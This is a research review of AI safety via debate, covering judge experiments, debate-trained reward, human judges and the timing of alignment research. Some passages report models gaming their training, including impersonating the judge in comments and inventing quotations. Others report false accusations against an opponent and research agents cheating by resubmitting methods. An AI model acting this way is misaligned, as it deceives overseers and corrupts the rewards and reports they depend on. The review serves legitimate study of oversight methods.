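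Results were weaker when the judge lacked skill. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. It beat consultancy, but by less than in the story experiments.

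Consultancy may also have been too weak a baseline, because an adviser forced to defend a wrong answer half the time is much less reliable than most real chatbots. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this requirement. A proposer model writes its own best solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The judge sees the problem and the solution, and decides whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

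The experiments tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
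| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said, for instance by running the critic's counterexample through the program. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism without checking it. A gap in ability to solve the problems was not enough to produce a gain. As a judge, Qwen3-4B gained nothing, even though it was 13 points worse than its debater at solving them.

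Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs can only suggest such a rule. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the results. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they report that the same three pairs also improved in mathematics, and describe the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. If that is right, testing debate on skill too early, with judges below that minimum, would have produced a null result regardless of debate's merits.

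Rebuttals again made no difference. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, so the method that worked was closer to the critique models of 2022 than to the long exchange Irving and colleagues had imagined.

### Debate as a training reward

Most of these experiments measured whether a judge reached better verdicts, whereas the original proposal was to train a model on the judge's verdicts. Training tests the judge much harder, because the model gets many chances to learn what the judge will wrongly accept.

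Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, in which debate training helps to make a model honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument requires debate to supply a reward that developers can trust. It also depends on assumptions about whether training converges, whether the model explores enough possible behaviour, and whether obfuscated arguments can be dealt with. Experiments have addressed only some of these requirements.

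In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Arcadia Alignment (2026) used best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each criticism. This produced about 52,500 pieces of text per problem and cost roughly $500. They could then estimate what a proposer would do if it always chose whichever of ten solutions the judge rated highest, against a critic that chose its criticisms the same way.

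On programming problems, choosing solutions that pleased the judge raised the proposer's win rate but made the solutions worse. Adding a critic reversed this, though choosing the most effective criticism worked no better, within the margin of error, than using an ordinary one. Rebuttals helped with programming and logic puzzles but hurt in formal mathematics. The main results cover only 28 problems, and picking from a fixed pool can't show behaviour that a model would learn only through long training.

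For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model decides the reward. The judge here was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

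In the ordinary method, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides eight times whether it is right. If the judge decides six times that it is right, her reward is 0.75. In debate, Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides, and he would receive the remaining 0.25. One model plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both roles.

Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by impersonating the judge in comments, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Alice's reward kept rising as her answers got worse. With Bob present, Alice didn't learn to impersonate the judge, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

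The peak itself was only slightly higher. Alice reached 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% in a comparison run that rewarded her for matching the known correct answers. Debate therefore closed

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The steadiness matters more, because on a task with no answer key developers would not know when to stop an ordinary run before it got worse.

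Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers in some runs, but training overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. In the main runs, they told Bob to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions, but training overrode that too because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. Without a word limit, Bob wrote at such length that he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training produces this kind of judge-hacking by default. They limited Bob to 150 words, which also stops him from properly explaining a subtle mistake.

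DeepMind's result conflicts in part with Arcadia Alignment's. Critics that did not learn alongside Alice were no better than having no critic in DeepMind's experiment, whereas an unoptimised critic was good enough in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-ten experiment. Perhaps the proposer has to train for a long time before it learns to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment's researchers raised a similar possibility.

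DeepMind's study is the closest test so far of what Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, and its results are moderately encouraging. But it covers only mathematics, where mistakes are usually definite enough for a critic to point to, and its judge was a model similar to the debaters rather than a person. Nobody has shown the same effect for research plans or policy recommendations.

### People as judges and debaters in 2026

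Carro and colleagues tested human judges on scientific and technical topics that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns of up to 100 words each. The experimenters chose judges so that roughly half started out with a mistaken belief. For example, a judge might think that supersonic aircraft have never existed, and then read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for them.

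In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while with a single adviser (consultancy) it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. They present this as support for debate with human judges, but the debate group started ten points lower. If people in both groups had guessed after reading, both would have finished near 50%, which would look like a nine-point gain for debate and almost no change for consultancy. Final accuracy was still about nine points higher with debate, but 57.6% is far below the accuracy of Michael's judges, who had practised debaters, verified quotations and the chance to ask questions.

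Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as the benefit carrying over, but the change was far from statistically significant. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate could mislead them as easily as help them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warned in 2019 that debate might work only for judges above some threshold, and the results with both people and models fit that idea. What makes a good judge is less clear. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who said they had relied on physical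 evidence tended to be more accurate, but the sample was small.

By 2026, people were also becoming less suitable as stand-ins for AI debaters. Three years earlier, GPT-4 had been unable to lie convincingly about a short story. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt et al., 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive across nearly 19,000 conversations, even when the experts chose their topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

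The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI system that was held to human writing speed and message length. Michael's debates already removed much of that advantage by limiting each turn to 750 characters and showing the judge both sides' statements together. People may therefore still be reasonable stand-ins for AI debaters in short, slow debates, but they are poor stand-ins when debaters can write as much as they like. DeepMind's experience with Bob suggests that length is one of the first things a trained debater will exploit.

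Hackenburg's result makes a single persuasive AI adviser look more dangerous, and it weakens any reassurance that comes from human liars having failed to fool human judges. It doesn't show that liars would win debates, because persuading someone in conversation is closer to consultancy, where no equally able opponent objects.

### Did the problems of 2019 come back?

In OpenAI's earlier experiments, dishonest debaters dodged questions or complained that the questions were badly posed. Early model debaters also failed to respond to each other, but mostly because they couldn't. Judges gave GPT-4 1.6 out of 5 for how well it engaged with its opponent. Human debaters got only 2.5, and in about a fifth of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't answered the other side.

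Training produced something closer to deliberate evasion. In DeepMind's runs, Alice sometimes declared that the problem was flawed, much as OpenAI's human liars had done, and she still did so occasionally with Bob present. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob began to invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the verdicts more reliable, although she started using capital letters and making accusations of her own. This is the best evidence so far that an extra round can help, but it comes from a test with a weakened judge.

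Kenton and colleagues report that other researchers saw the same tendency when they trained debaters on easier mathematics. The solutions improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. OpenAI's answer in 2019 was to make a debater lose after one exposed lie, but that rule works only if the judge can recognise the lie.

Ambiguity has been a smaller problem, partly because the experimenters designed their debates to prevent it. Bob did learn to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won him a majority of the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stick to one general position because they expected the models to blur their answers together otherwise. In Michael's study, a fine difference in meaning decided 8% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, or about two. Neither Michael's debates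 nor DeepMind's used cross-examination, the OpenAI rule that lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent.

None of these studies reports an obfuscated argument of the kind Barnes and Christiano described, and none was well designed to find one. A false claim about a short story usually conflicts with some passage, and an honest debater who has read the story can quote it. In 46% of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence. Those debaters could have won with better play, but even a very good debater can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Mathematics and programming offer more room for a hidden error, but the solutions were short enough for one model to check.

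One result from DeepMind resembles the trouble Barnes had with the water pipes. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob learned well when trained to say whether solutions were right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The cause may have been a judge that was inconsistent or hard to persuade, rather than a flaw that Bob couldn't locate, but the researchers didn't investigate further. These experiments also didn't test prover-estimator debate, the 2025 fix for obfuscated arguments.

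### Did debate improve with stronger debaters?

Michael's study gave the first hopeful sign. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised the judges' accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%. The theory predicts this pattern, because a skilled liar is more likely to mislead the judge when there is no skilled opponent to expose the lie. But neither change was statistically significant by itself, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill.

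Khan's and Arnesen's results pointed the same way, while Anthropic's showed no clear trend. All of these results come from tasks with a hidden text, where a stronger debater may just be better at finding the right quotation. On tasks that test the judge's skill, Elasky's successful pairs had the most capable models, but their judges were also more capable. In the DeepMind debate run that Kenton and colleagues examined most closely, Alice improved clearly for about the first 40% of training and Bob for only about the first 25%. The judge's verdicts stayed fairly reliable throughout.

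These studies mostly made small changes to the debaters and kept the judge close to them in ability. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability widens, comparing debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger system: the party game Mafia, a hunt for hidden flaws in code, and a simulated war game. They measured ability by Elo, the rating system used in chess. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at any given gap in ratings, but in all four contests that chance fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

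## When is it better to wait than to experiment now?

When tools keep improving, a job can finish sooner if it starts later. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when this happens for a long computation on a fixed budget. They assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months, a rule of thumb called Moore's law. A group can buy a computer and start today, or wait and buy a faster one with the same money. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

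### Waiting for a faster computer

Suppose a job would take T years on today's computer. If the group waits w years before buying, the job finishes after

w + T·2^(−w/1.5) years.

The first term is the wait and the second is the running time on the newer machine. Each extra month of waiting shortens the run by the same percentage, so it saves more time on a long run than on a short one. The saving exceeds the month lost as long as the run would still take more than 1.5/ln 2 years, or about 2.16 years (26 months). The group should therefore start any shorter job at once and put off a longer one until a new computer could finish it in 2.16 years, which means waiting 2.16 × ln(T/2.16) years.

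| Length of the job on today's computer | Best wait | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | 2.0 years |
| 3 years | 0.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 years | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 20 years | 4.8 years | 7.0 years |

If the group waits 1.8 years to start the five-year job, it can use a computer 2.3 times as fast and finish a year sooner. It could wait up to 4.3 years and still finish no later than if it had started immediately.

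Whether it is better to wait depends on how fast computers are forecast to improve. *Simulations* (2012) applies nearly the same rule to physicists' simulations, but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If computing power took three years to double instead of 18 months, the group that waited 1.8 years would finish its five-year job after 5.1 years, slightly later than if it had started immediately. If computers stopped improving, it would finish after 6.8 years.

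*Computational Asteroseismology* (2001), an astronomy thesis that cites the rule, describes a project that didn't wait. Its author built a specialised parallel computer, and processor speeds quadrupled soon afterwards. A new machine with only 16 processors could then have matched it in less space and for less money. The author saw no shame in this and attributed it to the nature of computer technology. The old machine had still made the project's method feasible.

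### Why experiments are different

The computing example leaves out one reason to wait. A computation gives the same number on an old machine as on a new one, but a toy experiment may give a different result from an experiment with a strong model. If it does, researchers have spent resources on the toy experiment and still have to run the later one.

Another difference favours starting early. The computing group knows exactly what to compute, but researchers often learn what to test from their first attempts. Irving learned from OpenAI's early trials that judges need to ask questions, and judges could ask them in the later human debates that succeeded.

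Skills and software also take time to build. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, made a prototype that trained an older type of language model on human feedback, but it didn't look promising enough to expand. Irving joined OpenAI around the same time, more convinced that language models were the right thing to work on. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019 and had to build much of the infrastructure for training language models itself. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-3, it would have had to start building that infrastructure in 2020.

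Finally, the formula does not account for when an answer arrives. Evidence about debate is much less useful if AI developers have already committed to another way of supervising their systems.

### Putting numbers on the choice

In *A Quest for Knowledge*, an economic model of research, a discovery's value is how much it improves people's decisions, including decisions on related questions. The same idea can help researchers decide when to run an experiment. Here is an example with invented numbers.

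A group plans to spend 100 researcher-months on a method, spread evenly over four years. There is a 30% chance that the method has a flaw that would make all of this work worthless. The group can run a test now, using people or a toy task, which would take six researcher-months. If the flaw exists, this test has a 40% chance of revealing it in a way that also holds for strong models. In two years, better models will allow a test that takes two researcher-months and finds the flaw 90% of the time. By then, half of the planned work will be done.

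If the group only runs the later test, it can expect to save

0.3 × 0.9 × 50 − 2 = 11.5 researcher-months.

If it only runs the early test, it can expect to save

0.3 × 0.4 × 100 − 6 = 6 researcher-months.

Waiting looks better. But a group that tests now and finds nothing can still test again in two years. The early test has a 12% chance of finding the flaw. There is an 18% chance that the flaw exists and the early test misses it. Running both tests, with the second only if needed, saves

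0.12 × 100 + 0.18 × 0.9 × 50 − 6 − 0.88 × 2 ≈ 12.3 researcher-months.

The early test therefore adds about 0.8 researcher-months to the value of waiting, so it is barely worth running. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones the decision depends on.

| Assumption | Later test only | Both tests | Gain from testing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 11.5 | 12.3 | +0.8 |
| Early test costs 2 months instead of 6 | 11.5 | 16.3 | +4.8 |
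| Early test has a 10% chance of revealing the flaw | 11.5 | 7.2 | −4.3 |
| 30% chance that the later test comes too late to matter | 7.5 | 9.9 | +2.5 |
| Without the early test, bad design cuts the later test's success rate to 70% | 8.5 | 12.3 | +3.8 |
| 5% chance that the early test condemns a sound method | 11.5 | 8.9 | −2.6 |
| Later test costs half a month instead of 2 | 13.0 | 13.7 | +0.7 |

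Leaving aside false alarms, missed deadlines and lessons about design, the early test is worth running if

f·q·(V − r·V′ + c′) > c.

Here f is the chance of a flaw, and q and r are the chances that the early and later tests reveal it. V is all the planned work, and V′ is the part that will remain at the time of the later test. The early test takes effort c and the later one c′. An early test is useless if nobody would change their plans because of it, however well its results transfer.

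If the method has a 70% chance of being sound, even a 5% risk of wrongly abandoning it after a false alarm loses the group 3.5 researcher-months on average, more than the early test was worth. A group can avoid most of this loss by treating an early failure as a reason to look again. Parrish and colleagues did roughly this after their first null result on debate, and some later experiments found a benefit.

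Data from other fields suggest that exploration is usually worthwhile. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, found in simulations that the labs would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations if they had never explored. But those labs were studying their subjects directly, whereas a researcher who studies a toy version of a future system gets weaker information for the same effort.

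### Was early research poor because the models were?

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2023 that pausing AI development would harm alignment research, because researchers could then test their ideas only on GPT-4-level or weaker models. As evidence, she wrote that before GPT-3 researchers had nothing even remotely like a general intelligence to study, so they spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and occasional toy experiments. She thought this work did very little good at best and spread misleading ideas at worst. Her examples included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a theory-focused organisation that she said had admitted failure, and Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", which she considered mostly irrelevant to modern systems.

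Belrose's own list of later successes weakens her argument. It starts with training chatbots on human feedback, a method researchers first developed on much simpler tasks. In early 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reported that learning from human judgements worked for Atari games and simple robotics. So at least one important method went from toy tasks to language models. Her examples of failure also come mostly from theorists, some of whom might have chosen theory even with better models. OpenAI's physics debates, which used no model, revealed a serious problem before GPT-3 existed.

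A pause also differs from a decision to wait, because a pause delays better models until it ends, whereas someone who put off an experiment in 2018 could expect them to arrive anyway. One reply to the argument was that researchers would have plenty to do during a pause, since they understood so little about how existing models work internally. Likewise, a researcher waiting for the right model for one experiment can usually find something else worth studying.

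Belrose's argument is still relevant to early theory, because without experiments to correct them, researchers can spend years building on a false assumption. But that is at least as much a reason to run some early experiments, even crude ones, as it is to wait.

### How far do early findings carry?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, took a middle position in his 2022 series *More Is Different for AI*. He described an engineering approach to the risks of future AI, which starts with problems in current systems, and a philosophical approach, which reasons about very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments about things no current system could do. Steinhardt at first leaned toward the engineering approach but came to think that most people who took it underrated philosophy. When asked about the balance, he guessed that the field defaulted to about 95% empirical evidence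 and 5% philosophy, and said he would prefer something closer to half and half.

His reason was that larger systems often behave in new ways. Some important failures may not exist in any current model, and they could appear too quickly for people to wait until they see them. This is a reason not to wait, but it also casts doubt on early experiments, which can't reveal a failure that the system isn't yet capable of.

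Steinhardt nevertheless thought that well-chosen experiments on current systems could tell researchers a lot about future ones. His best example from machine learning was adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, which researchers discovered in 2013. Networks have changed a great deal since then, but as far as Steinhardt knew in 2022, all of them still had the weakness, and the main partial remedy was still the same. He also described the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria when many of their colleagues thought they would learn little from such simple organisms. The group's work led to discoveries that became the basis of genetic engineering.

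One reader objected that the phage group knew what it was looking for, because biologists already knew a lot about humans and other complex organisms. Aliens who had only studied the bacterium *E. coli* might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. AI researchers are more like the aliens, since nobody has studied the systems they want to predict. Steinhardt had partly anticipated this, writing that the reason a finding generalises is often obvious only afterwards. His examples are also all successes, so they show that early findings can generalise but not how often they do.

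In debate and amplification, early problems seem to have predicted later results better than early successes did. The build-up of errors in the 2018 puzzles and the evasions of OpenAI's human debaters both reappeared in later work with language models, whereas the success with handwritten digits provided little evidence about human judges. A few examples can't establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that a problem found under easy conditions will often persist under harder ones, while a success may depend on the conditions being easy. Early experiments are therefore more worthwhile when researchers use them to look for ways a method could fail.

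### Which part should come first?

A project usually has several uncertain parts, and only some of them require better models. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) recommended starting with the parts that provide the most information per unit of time. He thought people naturally begin with the easy parts and then have to throw that work away when a hard part fails.

Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* explains his two ways of measuring this. Its author later disowned the advice for career planning, but for reasons that don't affect the arithmetic. Suppose a project succeeds only if two tasks both succeed. One takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and the other takes four hours and has a 40% chance.

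The first measure is the time a failure would save. Starting with the short task gives a 10% chance of avoiding four hours of work, which is worth 24 minutes on average. Starting with the long task gives a 60% chance of avoiding half an hour, worth 18 minutes. The short task should therefore come first. The second measure is the rate at which failures turn up,

λ = ln(1/p) / T,

where p is the chance of success and T is the time the task takes. This gives 0.21 per hour for the short task and 0.23 for the long one, so the order reverses. The two measures disagree because the first assumes that a failure shows only when the task is finished, while the second assumes that it can show at any moment.

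For debate in 2018, both measures would probably have favoured testing human judges first. Suppose a team gave the digit game a 95% chance of working and expected it to take two months, and gave human judging a 60% chance and six months. The failure rates would be about 0.03 and 0.09 per month. Starting with the judges would also save more time on average, 0.8 months compared with 0.3 for starting with the digit game. These numbers are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they changed by a fairly large amount, because few people would have been surprised that the digit game worked.

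Steinhardt's method assumes that a task takes the same time whenever someone does it. That was clearly false for tests with trained language-model debaters, which were impossible or extremely expensive in 2018 and affordable a few years later. A team couldn't sensibly have begun with such a test, however informative it would have been. Experiments on human judges didn't get easier in the same way, because people don't read faster or reason better when models improve. Combining Steinhardt's method with the waiting calculation suggests that, of the parts that could make a project fail, a team should start with those that aren't becoming easier or less expensive.

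### What kinds of work are best done early?

The philosopher Toby Ord considered a longer timescale in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which compares reasons to work early with reasons to wait. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. People see distant problems less clearly, so a researcher may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach to it. Someone else may solve the problem anyway, or later tools may make it much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

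Other work gains from an early start. A group heading in the wrong direction benefits more from correcting course sooner. Someone who learns a skill early has longer to use it, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has many stages that people must complete in order, which Ord called serial depth. He was least certain about this effect, since examples from business suggested that such sequences needed a couple of years at most.

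The history of debate suggests that research can take years. More than five years passed between Barnes and Christiano's account of obfuscated arguments and the corrected proof of a repair. More effort might have shortened this, but nobody could have started on the repair before the failure was known, and others need time to find mistakes in a proof.

Ord's estimate of less than a tenth was a judgement, not a measurement, and he made an exception for early research that tells people which problems to work on. That exception covers much of the work on debate before 2020. The physics debates were meant to find out whether the method deserved more work, so Ord would have counted them as course setting, which he thought people should do early. He would have wanted to delay more specific work, such as training a debate system for a particular kind of question.

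His advice also assumed plenty of time. In the expert survey he cited, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. In 2026 he returned to the question in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which is about planning when nobody knows when AI will transform the world. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. With a range this wide, a field can't choose one best starting date, so some people have to do work that would be useful in three years while others build things that will matter only if there is more time.

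A commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought the balance of work should favour short timelines, because work aimed at an early deadline usually stays useful if the deadline turns out to be later, while work aimed at a late deadline is less often useful if the deadline comes early. Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of a July 2026 interview with him. The commenter's argument is a reason to run a cheap test of debate now even if a better one will be possible in five years. The argument is weaker for expensive tests that tie researchers to a particular model, because the results may go out of date quickly.

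### What changes when models do the research?

By 2026, a researcher who waits may get cheaper labour as well as a better model to study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattering users or complying with disguised harmful requests, in small open models. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. They read the literature, wrote training programs, and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the trained models on several public tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability.

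The leading methods also reduced all ten problems on tests the agents had never seen. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of trying methods. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would cost roughly $130 for that time, not counting the chips. Each researcher received $150 an hour, or up to $1,200.

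The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. But it shows that agents can now cheaply run a large search through training methods that would take people months. Hiring people for such a search would make little sense if agents could do it next year.

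Waiting for cheaper labour saves money on a job of any length, but it gets only long jobs done sooner. If agents two years from now could work ten times as fast, waiting for them would mean an earlier finish only for jobs that would take more than about 2.2 years today. In the value-of-information example, cutting the cost of the later test by three quarters barely changed the gain from testing now, because most of that gain came from getting the answer sooner.

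The agents also relied on earlier human work. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% built on an approach that researchers had published in 2023. The agents closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with an initial literature review and 20.7% without one. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so this difference is only suggestive. If it holds up, early research has the further benefit of giving later automated researchers something to build on. People also had to choose or build the tests, so it may be worth producing datasets and tests early and leaving the search for methods that score well on them until later.

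Debate research is a harder case because the agents needed a trustworthy score. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public tests, and they name scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge as examples of research that is hard to supervise. Agents could still do parts of it, such as comparing hundreds of debate formats on questions with known answers. But if they claimed to have proved that debate works on questions no person can answer, someone would have to judge whether the proof was right.

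*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating alignment research could lead to false confidence. Much of this research involves vague tasks that are hard to check, so automated work could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if none of the agents were trying to sabotage it. The paper, which Irving co-authored, is especially awkward for anyone who wants to leave debate research to AI, because they would need something like debate before they could trust the results.

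Some agents also cheated despite the strict scoring. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score. None of the cheating affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported, but the agents made little effort to hide it. Such cheating would be harder to catch in research without fixed tests.

### Tests for a decision to wait

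Someone who is thinking of putting off an experiment can ask:

- **What can't current models do, and what would end the wait?** "The models are too weak" is too vague. "They can't answer an opponent's objection" is something a researcher can check every few months with a small prototype.
- **Can people, existing models or a proof answer part of the question now?** If so, only the rest of the experiment has to wait.
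- **Would an early result change anyone's plans?** If researchers would dismiss a failure as the fault of weak models and a success as the fault of an easy task, the experiment isn't worth running yet.
- **Is the experiment getting cheaper?** Training runs and large searches usually are. Studies of human judges mostly aren't.
- **What needs to be ready when better models arrive?** Datasets, trained judges and software can take years, so work on them may have to start during the wait.
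- **Will there be time to act on the answer?** The schedule has to include fixing whatever the experiment finds, and should still work if models improve at half the expected speed.
- **What will the researcher do in the meantime?** Waiting costs little if the alternative is valuable work, but a lot if the alternative is elaborating a theory that nobody is testing.
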